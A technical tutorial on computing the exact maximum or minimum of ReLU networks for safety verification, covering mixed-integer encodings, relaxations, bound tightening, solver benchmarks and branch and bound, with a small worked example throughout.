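# Finding the exact maximum or minimum of a ReLU network, and what this offers for safety analysis

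## The maximum of a ReLU network and why it matters for safety

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its inputs are numbers describing a situation, such as the brightness of each pixel from a car's camera, and its outputs are numbers describing a response, such as a steering angle. Training sets the adjustable numbers so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Training doesn't guarantee how the network will respond to other inputs, and there are far too many possible inputs to check one at a time.

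For many tasks, nobody can write down what a correct output would be. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat correctly. Limits are easier to state, such as Albarghouthi's example of a plant robot that must stay under a speed limit to avoid endangering people working nearby. If a network sets the robot's speed, we can check the limit by finding the highest speed the network ever commands over all the inputs it could receive.

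A computer can find the exact maximum output of a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) and prove that no permitted input gives a larger one. Two methods do this. Mixed-integer programming rewrites the network as linear constraints plus a set of 0-or-1 choices and passes them to a general-purpose solver. Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. Both rely on the network being made of linear pieces.

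### Why the function is piecewise linear

A ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). In a feed-forward network the neurons sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by numbers called weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to this weighted sum. Write h₀ = x for the input, and Wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and biases of layer i. Then

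aᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and hᵢ = max(0, aᵢ),

and the last layer usually leaves out the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative.

ReLU networks include several other common designs. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that the convolutional layers common in image recognition are a special case, and that extra neurons can imitate connections that skip a layer. A ReLU network can also compute the larger of two numbers, since max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v. Many classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. But softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so an analyst who only wants to know which label scores highest can work with the raw scores.

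A neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. (At exactly zero the output is 0 whichever word one uses, and authors differ.) The activation pattern for an input is the list of which neurons are active and which are inactive. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x from −1 to 3.

| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) | Largest value |
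|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | active | inactive | x | 1, at x = 1 |
| 1 to 3 | active | active | 2 − x | 1, at x = 1 |

Two neurons have four conceivable patterns, but only three occur, because x cannot be below 0 and above 1 at once. The graph is flat at 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls to −1 at x = 3, so the maximum is 1.

A ReLU network of any depth computes a linear function plus a constant on the inputs that share an activation pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) argue this layer by layer in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first layer's weighted sums are linear functions of the input plus constants. When the pattern is fixed, each active neuron passes its sum on unchanged and each inactive one outputs zero, so the first layer's outputs have the same form. The second layer's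 weighted sums therefore do too, and so on up to the output. This formula applies where every active neuron's sum is positive and every inactive neuron's sum is zero or negative. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the input, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a flat-sided region, called a linear region.

Their worked example has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. When x > 0 and y > x, the first two neurons of each layer are active, the third is inactive, and the output is −x. The network has seven activation patterns but only three distinct formulas. Because the two counts can differ, the term "linear region" needs care, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of it in the literature. For optimisation, the useful definition is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern, since solvers search over these sets.

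Conversely, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that a ReLU network can compute any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. A method that can maximise any ReLU network can therefore maximise any such function, which hints that the method will not always be fast.

Maximising a linear function over one flat-sided region is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. In principle, we can therefore find the exact maximum by solving one linear program per region and keeping the best answer. For very small networks, cruder enumeration also works. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, maximised networks with three inputs and a single layer of 32 ReLUs. The maximum over a box must then lie at a corner where three planes meet, each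 plane being either a side of the box or a boundary at which some neuron switches. There were 8,436 triples of planes to try. Enumeration becomes impractical for larger networks, because a network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ activation patterns. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use as a test case have 300 ReLUs each, and although many of their patterns never occur, too many do to list.

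### Two questions about the worst case

Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, set out two problems. One is output maximisation:

maximise c·f(x) subject to x ∈ X.

X is the set of permitted inputs, described by linear inequalities, and c is a list of weights on the outputs that the analyst chooses. If the only output is a steering angle, c = 1 gives the sharpest turn in one direction and c = −1 the sharpest in the other. For a classifier, c can pick out the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. If the maximum of that difference is negative, the network doesn't choose that wrong label for any input in X. Strong and colleagues give the example of a network that steers a car from camera images, and ask how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if every pixel may be off by up to 5%. Here X is the box of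 all images within 5% of the true one.

Their other problem is minimum perturbation:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖∞ subject to f(x) ∈ B.

Here x₀ is a given input and B is a set of bad outputs. The L-infinity distance, ‖·‖∞, is the largest change made to any single input number. It suits these methods because it can be expressed with linear constraints. The solver minimises one number t while requiring every input number to stay within t of its original value. For example, the problem could be to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network mistake a person for a stop sign. B must include its boundary, because otherwise there may be no smallest change, only changes whose sizes approach a limit without reaching it.

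In the running example, the output at x₀ = 0.5 is 0.5, and we count any output of 0 or below as bad. To the left of x₀, the output reaches 0 at x = 0, which is 0.5 away. To the right, it rises before falling to 0 at x = 2, which is 1.5 away. The minimum perturbation is therefore 0.5.

Most work on proving properties of networks has asked yes/no questions rather than computing a maximum. A property has the form "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", where Y is the set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that decides whether the property holds, and a counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Suppose the property is that the steering error never exceeds 10 degrees. If a verifier confirms it, the worst error might be 9.9 degrees or 0.1. If the verifier returns a counterexample, that input's error might exceed the limit slightly or by 60 degrees, and worse inputs may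 exist. Knowing the maximum error answers the yes/no question for every threshold. When a regulation or a physical limit fixes the threshold in advance, the yes/no answer is enough, and a verifier can stop once it has that answer. Often no threshold is fixed, and engineers want to know the worst case before deciding what to tolerate.

### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

The network's output on any permitted input is a lower bound on the true maximum, p*. Proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers all permitted inputs, which no amount of sampling can provide.

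Adversarial attacks search for inputs with bad outputs, and the best value they find is a lower bound on the true maximum. Most follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps this way and moves back into X whenever a step leaves it. In the running example, a gradient search that starts at x = −0.5 never moves and returns 0, because both neurons are inactive there and the gradient is zero. A search that starts at x = 0.2 and takes small steps climbs to 1, which is the true maximum. But the second run gives no more evidence than the first that its answer is the maximum. Each answer is only the best value found so far, which is called the incumbent in optimisation.

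A failed attack can be falsely reassuring. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a test set in which every property is false. Its designers deliberately made some of the counterexamples hard for attacks such as PGD to find, so an attack can fail on those networks even though a counterexample exists.

The simplest way to bound p* from above is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. In the running example, x lies in [−1, 3], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 3]. The other weighted sum, x − 1, lies in [−2, 2], so its ReLU lies in [0, 2]. The output is the first ReLU minus twice the second, so interval arithmetic places it between 0 − 4 = −4 and 3 − 0 = 3. The true range is −1 to 1. The upper bound of 3 is valid, since no output exceeds it, but it is three times the true maximum.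 To output 3, the network would need x = 3 in one neuron and x ≤ 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track that both neurons receive the same x. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the method returns the interval from −1 to 1.

The slack accumulates from layer to layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that on deep networks the intervals often become so wide that they rule out nothing of interest. Strong and colleagues criticize loose bounds in general for the same reason, noting that we can guarantee little about a car if we know only that its most extreme steering angle is between −40 and 80 degrees.

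Together, gradient ascent from −0.5 and interval arithmetic show that 0 ≤ p* ≤ 3. The optimality gap, the distance between the incumbent and the best proved bound, is therefore 3. An exact optimiser works until this gap is zero or small enough to ignore. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) builds a verifier around this idea. It looks for the minimum of a score that should stay positive, so the inputs it finds give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds. When the two bounds meet to within a chosen tolerance, the result is a safety margin, the distance between the worst case and the point of failure.

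A wide gap may mean that the attack missed the worst input or that the proved bound is too loose. One way to find out is to improve one of the two and see how much the gap shrinks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports such an experiment on three image classifiers of increasing size, with perturbations measured by ordinary straight-line distance. The bounds from an established method, α-CROWN, were extremely loose in almost all cases, especially on the large networks. A method designed for this kind of perturbation proved bounds much closer to what PGD had found, so a large part of the original gap on those networks came from α-CROWN's loose bounds.

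For minimum perturbation, a bad input found at distance d shows that the minimum is at most d, and a proof that every input within distance r is fine shows that it is at least r. In the running example, for any r below 0.5, ReLU(x) is always active and ReLU(x − 1) is always inactive when x ranges over [0.5 − r, 0.5 + r]. Interval arithmetic therefore loses nothing, and its lower bound on the output is 0.5 − r, which is positive. So no change smaller than 0.5 can do harm, and the input x = 0 shows that a change of exactly 0.5 does. Interval arithmetic overshot by 2 on the earlier problem but is exact here because neither neuron can switch over the smaller set of inputs. Much of the engineering in exact solvers goes into finding neurons that cannot switch.

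### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no. In the running example, a program can fail to be sound or complete when checking properties of the form "f(x) ≤ τ for every x from −1 to 3".

With τ = 4, interval arithmetic proves the property, since its bound is 3. With τ = 2, the property is still true, but a bound of 3 is too loose to prove it. A program that uses only interval arithmetic must return "unknown", so it is sound but incomplete. With τ = 0.5, the property is false, and x = 1 is a counterexample. A program that ran gradient ascent from −0.5, found nothing above 0 and reported the property as true would be unsound. This failure is worse for safety, because someone may rely on a guarantee that does not exist.

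Papers define "sound" the same way but differ in how they define "complete". Strong and colleagues call an algorithm complete if it reports a violation only when one exists. That definition alone would include a program that always answers "unknown", a problem they avoid by adding that an algorithm that is both sound and complete must give a correct answer if it terminates. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) also requires that a complete solver never return "unknown", and it lists termination as a separate requirement. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it predicts every true property to be true. These definitions are equivalent for a sound program that always stops with a yes or a no.

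In practice, complete verifiers often hit a time limit. A yes/no verifier that runs out of time may return no answer. An optimiser that has tracked both the best value found so far (the incumbent) and a proved upper bound can still return an interval that contains the maximum. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, it also answers the yes/no question.

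## Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Businesses use such programs for tasks like scheduling, so powerful general-purpose solvers already exist. To use a solver on a ReLU network, we have to express the function max(0, a) with linear constraints. We can do this by adding just one variable per neuron, which must be either 0 or 1.

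### Encoding one ReLU

Let a be a neuron's weighted sum and h its output. Suppose we know two numbers, L and U, such that a lies between them for every permitted input. These are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If L is negative and U is positive, the neuron could be in either state, and we call it unstable. We give it a variable z that records its state (1 for active, 0 for inactive) and impose

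h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ a − L(1 − z), h ≤ Uz, z ∈ {0, 1}.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove that this encoding is exact by checking both values of z:

- If z = 0, then h ≤ Uz becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 forces h = 0. Since h ≥ a, only inputs with a ≤ 0 remain. The constraint h ≤ a − L excludes nothing further, because a is never below L.
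- If z = 1, then h ≤ a − L(1 − z) becomes h ≤ a, which together with h ≥ a forces h = a. Since h ≥ 0, only inputs with a ≥ 0 remain. The constraint h ≤ U excludes nothing further, because a is never above U.

Either way, h = max(0, a). This is called a "big-M" encoding because textbooks use M for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here the constants are −L and U.

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) for x from −1 to 3. The weighted sums are x, which lies in [−1, 3], and x − 1, which lies in [−2, 2]. The whole problem is therefore:

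maximise h₁ − 2h₂ subject to

−1 ≤ x ≤ 3,

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ x + (1 − z₁), h₁ ≤ 3z₁,

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x − 1, h₂ ≤ x − 1 + 2(1 − z₂), h₂ ≤ 2z₂,

z₁, z₂ ∈ {0, 1}.

The solution is x = 1, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. For a deeper network, we write the same constraints for every neuron. Each layer's weighted sums are linear in the previous layer's outputs, so we need nothing else to connect the layers.

Tjeng and colleagues extend the encoding to networks that compute the maximum of several numbers, as many image networks do, by using one 0-or-1 variable for each number. They can also minimise the size of a perturbation without adding more 0-or-1 variables, whether they measure it by the largest change, the sum of the changes or the straight-line distance.

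### The triangle relaxation

With N unstable neurons, there are 2ᴺ ways to set the z variables, too many to try one by one. Solvers start from an easier problem, a linear program in which each z may take any value from 0 to 1. This problem is called a relaxation because it allows every solution of the true problem and others as well. Its maximum is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum.

To see how much more it allows, fix a and ask how large h can be. The constraint h ≤ Uz loosens as z rises, while h ≤ a − L(1 − z) tightens, because L is negative. The largest h occurs where the two limits are equal:

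Uz = a − L(1 − z), so z = (a − L)/(U − L) and h ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L).

On a graph of h against a, this upper limit is the line from (L, 0) to (U, U). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, while the relaxation allows every point in the triangle. Tjeng and colleagues note that Ehlers had used the same triangle in a 2017 verifier.

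In the running example, the relaxation allows h₁ to be as large as 3(x + 1)/4. Maximising h₁ − 2h₂ means setting h₁ to this limit and making h₂ as small as possible, which is 0 for x ≤ 1 and x − 1 for x > 1. The maximum is at x = 1, where h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0, so the upper bound is 1.5. The true maximum is 1, and interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 3.

Suppose we had used L = −10 and U = 10 for the first neuron. These bounds are valid, so the mixed-integer program still has the right answer. But the relaxation now allows h₁ to reach 10(x + 10)/20, which is 5.5 at x = 1. This raises the upper bound from 1.5 to 5.5, which is worse than the bound from interval arithmetic. Loose values of L and U give the solver a weaker starting point and usually more work.

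The solver closes the remaining gap by fixing z variables. With the tight bounds, setting z₁ = 1 forces h₁ = x, and the relaxation's maximum falls to 1. Setting z₁ = 0 forces h₁ = 0, and the maximum is 0. Fixing this one variable both ways therefore proves that the true maximum is 1, the larger of the two values.

### Finding L and U

Good bounds also let us remove variables. If L is zero or more, the neuron is always active, so h = a. If U is zero or less, it is always inactive, so h = 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable and needs no 0-or-1 variable. Removing a variable halves the number of possible settings.

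There are three main ways to compute the bounds. To compare them, suppose the running example's output, f(x), feeds into another ReLU, so we need bounds on it. Its true range is −1 to 1.

- Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 3], at almost no cost.
- Linear programming maximises and minimises the weighted sum over the triangle relaxation of the earlier layers. It gives [−1, 1.5] and takes two linear programs per neuron.
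- A small MIP for each bound keeps the z variables of the earlier layers whole. It gives the exact range, [−1, 1], but each bound is now a smaller version of the problem that we set out to solve.

Each layer's bounds depend on those of earlier layers, so the usual procedure works forward from the input. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer when X is a box, because the inputs can vary independently.

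The slack builds up in later layers. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the widths of its incoming intervals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If each neuron has 50 incoming weights of size 0.1, every layer multiplies the width by 5. Even if each ReLU cut its interval in half, the width would grow 2.5-fold per layer, or about 9,500-fold over ten layers, while the true range may hardly grow.

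The effort worth spending on bounds depends on the size of the problem. In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Grimstad and Andersson minimised the output of one network while requiring a second network to output a fixed value. They allowed ten minutes in total for finding bounds and solving the problem, and stopped each small MIP after one second. A MIP that stops early still gives a valid but looser bound. The table shows the average total time and the number of problems solved out of five.

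| Inputs | ReLUs in the two networks | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | Small MIPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 0.5 s (5) | 0.5 s (5) | 4 s (5) |
| 4 | 140 | 3.6 s (5) | 1.7 s (5) | 9 s (5) |
| 5 | 220 | 204 s (4) | 144 s (4) | 109 s (5) |
| 6 | 320 | 433 s (2) | 393 s (2) | 274 s (5) |

For the largest problems, computing bounds with the small MIPs took 196 seconds, and solving the main problem then took 78 seconds. Interval arithmetic took only 0.3 seconds, but the solver then ran out of time on three of the five problems. On the small problems, the extra time spent on bounds was wasted. Five problems per size is a small sample, but the benefit of the small MIPs grows steadily with problem size. Grimstad and Andersson also report an oil-production problem with ten embedded networks in which the solver found the optimum with bound tightening but no feasible solution without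 it.

Some problems also restrict the outputs, as in minimum perturbation, where f(x) must fall in the bad set. This can in principle tighten the bounds on earlier neurons. Grimstad and Andersson tested this on ten small random networks by forcing the output to be exactly zero. The average width of the bounds fell by 24% when they required every z variable in the network to be an integer, but by less than 2% when they used linear programs, even repeatedly. The triangles in the linear programs are so loose that restricting the output does little to tighten the bounds on earlier neurons.

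Researchers have also looked for methods that give tighter bounds than bound propagation but need less computation than solving a full MIP for each neuron. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) combines bound tightening and mixed-integer programming with a rolling horizon, which handles a long problem one stretch at a time. Using a network to control a machine over several steps has an effect similar to adding depth, because the output at one step affects the input at the next and errors in the bounds accumulate. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) compares tightening strategies for this setting.

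### From the first encodings to MIPVerify

Engineers were optimising over max(0, a) before anyone applied the method to neural networks. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trace the first detailed comparison of encodings of this function to a 2014 sewer study by Joseph-Duran and colleagues, who used it to model overflow.

In 2017, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess used mixed-integer programming to measure how much perturbation a network can withstand, and Lomuscio and Maganti used it to find which outputs a network can reach. Both encodings replaced L and U with the symmetric bounds −M and M, where M is the larger of −L and U. In the running example, this changes the first neuron's interval from [−1, 3] to [−3, 3] and raises the relaxation's upper bound from 1.5 to 2. It can also make a stable neuron look unstable, since a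 sum known to lie between 2 and 5 is then bounded only by −5 and 5. Fischetti and Jo (2018) kept the two bounds separate.

Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier, MIPVerify, that improves on separate bounds in two ways. First, it computes L and U only for the inputs in question, such as images close to a given one, instead of for all possible images. Second, it uses progressive bound tightening. It starts with interval arithmetic for each neuron and stops there if the neuron is shown to be stable, because a tighter bound would not change the encoding. It solves linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. A similar check drops any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest, since that label can never have the top score.

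The earlier verifiers had no public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the value of each improvement by removing it from their own program. They used a network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. For each test image, the program had to find a change of at most 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that altered the label, or prove that none existed. These are the average times per image:

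| Version of the program | Finding bounds | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.4 s | 0.1 s | 3.5 s |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.7 s | 0.1 s | 7.8 s |
| Bounds for all possible images | 1.5 s | 56.5 s | 58.0 s |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s |

The times for the version with bounds for all possible images exclude a single hour spent computing reusable bounds. Progressive tightening only halved the total time, while separate bounds made the program more than a thousand times faster. The network suited the method because its developers had trained it to keep bounds on its worst-case error small. On average, only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable near a test image.

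The number of unstable ReLUs predicts the difficulty much better than the total number does. Another network with the same design but different training had 546 unstable ReLUs on average and took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds, while one with 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. For the smaller network, the program could not rule out any labels in advance.

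On the 4,804-ReLU network, MIPVerify found harmful changes for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. Projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier, had found harmful changes for 4.11%. The attack missed more when larger changes were allowed. On a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4, it found harmful changes for 39.22% of the images, but the true figure was 48.98%, so an engineer who relied on the attack would have underestimated the failure rate by almost ten percentage points.

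The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 units, and the program ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But that network misclassified 73% of its test images even without perturbation, so we can learn little from the result about accurate networks of that size. Strong and colleagues later compared their own optimiser, MarabouOpt, with MIPVerify.

### Tighter encodings

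The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation if all we know about a neuron is that a lies between L and U. But a is a weighted sum of several inputs, and we usually have bounds on each of them. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show what the triangle misses with a neuron that computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with x₁ and x₂ each between 0 and 1.

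Here L = −1.5 and U = 0.5. At the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the weighted sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows h to reach 0.5 × (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25. Other inputs, such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, have the same weighted sum, and the triangle gives the same bound for all of them. The inequality h ≤ 0.5x₂ holds for every true input and output of this neuron, so adding it excludes none of them, and it tightens the bound at the corner to h ≤ 0. With more inputs the error can be much larger. For a neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ, Anderson and colleagues find a corner where the true output is 0 and the big-M relaxation allows γn/2.

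Two encodings have the tightest possible relaxation for a single neuron. One makes two copies of the neuron's inputs, one for the active state and one for the inactive state, and uses the binary variable z to switch between them. One copy can be eliminated by substitution, but each neuron still needs its own version of the other, so the number of variables grows with the product of the widths of neighbouring layers. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons, for example, require 10,000 extra variables.

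The other encoding adds no variables but has an inequality for every subset of the inputs, so a neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of them. For the two-input neuron above, the four inequalities are

h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z, h ≤ x₁ − 0.5z, h ≤ x₂ − 0.5z, h ≤ 0.5z.

The outer two inequalities, for the full set and the empty set, are a rearrangement of the encoding we already had. The inner two are new. Adding h ≤ x₂ − 0.5z to h ≤ 0.5z gives 2h ≤ x₂, which is the missing inequality h ≤ 0.5x₂.

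A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ inequalities, too many to write out when n is in the hundreds, but the solver can add them as needed. It starts with the big-M encoding, solves the relaxation, and looks for an inequality that the solution violates. Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the most violated one takes time proportional to n. The solver adds that inequality, known as a cut, and solves again.

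They tested the encodings on two digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs each. The networks had the same design, but they trained one of them with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty for the total absolute size of the weights. For each network they set 100 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The average times, which are geometric means, were:

| Encoding | Standard training | L1 regularisation |
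|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Copies of the inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |

The copies and the cuts are based on equally tight relaxations, but their solve times differ greatly. On the regularised network, the copies were even slower than plain big-M. The solver splits the problem into parts and solves a linear program for each one. A tighter relaxation means fewer parts, but the extra variables from copying make every linear program slower. Anderson and colleagues also cite a common observation among specialists that the standard algorithm for linear programs tends to perform poorly with this kind of copying. A solver can avoid most of this slowdown by adding cuts only where they help.

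In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) divide a neuron's inputs into groups and add one variable for each group's share of the weighted sum. The encoding is equivalent to big-M with a single group and is the tightest possible for the neuron with one group per input. Splitting any group in two adds a variable but makes the relaxation strictly tighter, so the analyst can choose the balance between size and tightness. Tsay and colleagues suggest grouping inputs whose weights have similar sizes, because a weight of 100 in the same group as a weight of 1 leaves the smaller contribution almost unconstrained. With a limit of one hour per problem, their encoding solved 25% more problems than big-M and was 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems it solved.

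The two encodings of Anderson and colleagues let each of a neuron's inputs vary independently within its own bounds. In deeper layers the inputs are rarely independent, because they are all computed from the same earlier values. Tsay and colleagues capture some of this dependence by using linear programs to bound how much each group of inputs contributes to the weighted sum. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, a perfect relaxation of each neuron doesn't guarantee a perfect relaxation of the whole network.

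### Training networks that are easier to optimise

The same solver can take seconds on one network and time out on another of the same size. Plate and colleagues studied what kind of training makes a network easy to optimise, using 1,080 small networks. Each had two inputs and was trained to approximate one of three standard test functions with many hills and valleys. The networks had between one and ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and they differed in activation function and in the strength of L1 regularisation. They gave the solver, Gurobi, five minutes to find each network's minimum output.

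The table compares networks that use each technique with otherwise similar networks that lack it. A time ratio of 0.5 means the solver needed half as long with the technique.

| Technique | Width of bounds (ratio) | Change in share of stable neurons | Solving time (ratio) | Problems solved, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs for bounds | 0.54 | +5.5 points | 0.57 | 912 and 911 of 1,080 |
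| Rescaling the weights | 0.39 | none | 0.94 | 307 and 303 of 360 |
| Rescaling, then linear programs | 0.16 | +7.2 points | 0.47 | 299 and 303 of 360 |
| L1 regularisation, strength 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | +21.6 points | 0.06 | 358 and 151 of 360 |
| Dropout, 10% | 12.8 | −20.4 points | 5.8 | 146 and 217 of 240 |

Regularisation had by far the largest effect. Without it, the solver could not find the minimum of any network with 50 neurons per layer and more than four layers. Even the weakest setting, 10⁻⁷, raised the number of solved problems from 151 to 287. The time ratios leave out the problems that regularisation made solvable, because they cover only problems that the solver finished both with and without the technique. Strong regularisation made the networks less accurate, especially on the most rugged of the three functions. Moderate regularisation did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy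 on new data.

The digit classifiers of Anderson and colleagues show the same pattern on a more realistic task. L1 regularisation raised the share of stable ReLUs from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on test images rose slightly, from 97.2% to 98.0%. With the plain big-M encoding, the solver then solved 70 of the 100 problems, up from 21.

Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues choose the multipliers to make the weights as small as possible overall, which also shrinks L and U. This barely helped the solver, because shrinking a, h, L and U by the same factor only makes the triangle smaller and doesn't change the relaxation's bound on the output. Any benefit must come from the solver's rounding and numerical tolerances.

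The same reasoning casts doubt on the combined result. Rescaling followed by linear programs has a better time ratio than linear programs alone (0.47 against 0.57), but the two averages cover different networks. The 0.57 average includes networks whose ReLUs have capped outputs, and linear programs tighten the bounds of those networks less. Plate and colleagues also note that a few outliers may account for much of the combined speedup.

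Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each step of training, so the network can't depend on any single one and learns redundant ways to compute the same thing. Developers use it to improve performance on new data. In this study, dropout made the solver five to six times slower on the problems it could still solve, and the networks had about four times as many linear regions. Plate and colleagues conclude that redundancy trades off against the speed of exact optimisation. They tested dropout on only one of the three functions, and all their networks were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ for other functions and larger networks.

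Pruning removes redundancy after a network has learned its task. Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of pruning in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. Weight pruning deletes the smallest individual weights, and node pruning deletes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. The third kind also deletes neurons, but first trains the network with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They trained 780 networks on one of the test functions Plate and colleagues had used, and 260 on a model of a chemical plant that makes hydrogen-rich gas. The networks had between about 10,000 and 200,000 weights and biases, and the solver had two hours for each.

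Pruning made optimisation between ten and ten thousand times faster, with larger gains for larger networks. The solver timed out on the largest unpruned networks, but could solve them after pruning removed 60% of the neurons with the special penalty, 80% of the neurons without it, or 99% of the individual weights. The pattern was similar with a second, open-source solver, so it isn't specific to Gurobi.

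The gain comes partly from having fewer z variables and partly from tighter bounds. Lastrucci and colleagues prove that setting weights to zero can never widen the intervals from interval arithmetic if the other weights stay the same. In the width formula above, each weight contributes its absolute value times the width of its input, so deleting a weight cannot increase the sum. The proof doesn't cover the retraining that normally follows pruning, which could widen the intervals again, but they stayed narrow in the experiments. In the deepest of the large networks, the average width before pruning was about 10¹⁰, and pruning with the special penalty reduced it by up to ten orders of magnitude.

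On the chemical plant, deleting weights let the solver finish in seconds on large networks that had timed out, and average errors were mostly below 1%. But for a small, deep network on the test function, deleting 99% of the weights raised the average error by up to 70 percentage points.

A pruned network is a different function from the original, so its maximum may differ. Lastrucci and colleagues describe work by Pham and colleagues that optimises a pruned network and then transfers the solution, an input, to the original. The original network's output on that input is a lower bound on the original's maximum, but the upper bound proved for the pruned network does not apply to the original. Engineers who want to rely on that upper bound have to deploy the pruned network.

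## Branch and bound, and how a yes/no verifier becomes an optimiser

The triangle relaxation leaves a gap, which a MIP solver closes by fixing z variables. General-purpose solvers use this method, called branch and bound, on any MIP. Researchers have also written branch-and-bound programs specifically for neural networks that bound each part of the problem faster. Most of these programs began as yes/no verifiers, but a small change can often make them find a maximum instead.

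### The algorithm

Here a subproblem is the original problem with some of the ReLUs fixed as active or inactive. The algorithm keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It also keeps an incumbent, the best actual output found so far. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list and solve its relaxation. The maximum is an upper bound on every true output in the subproblem. If the relaxation has no solution, no input produces this combination of states, so discard the subproblem.
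2. Run the real network on the input that maximised the relaxation. If the output is higher than the incumbent, make it the new incumbent.
3. If the upper bound is no higher than the incumbent, discard the subproblem.
4. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that is still unstable and add two subproblems to the list, one with this ReLU active and one with it inactive.

The search ends when the list is empty. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) for x from −1 to 3, it needs one split:

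| Subproblem | Upper bound | Input tested | True output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 1.5 | x = 1 | 1 | The incumbent becomes 1; split the first ReLU |
| First ReLU active | 1 | x = 1 | 1 | Discard, since the bound equals the incumbent |
| First ReLU inactive | 0 | x = 0 | 0 | Discard, since the bound is below the incumbent |

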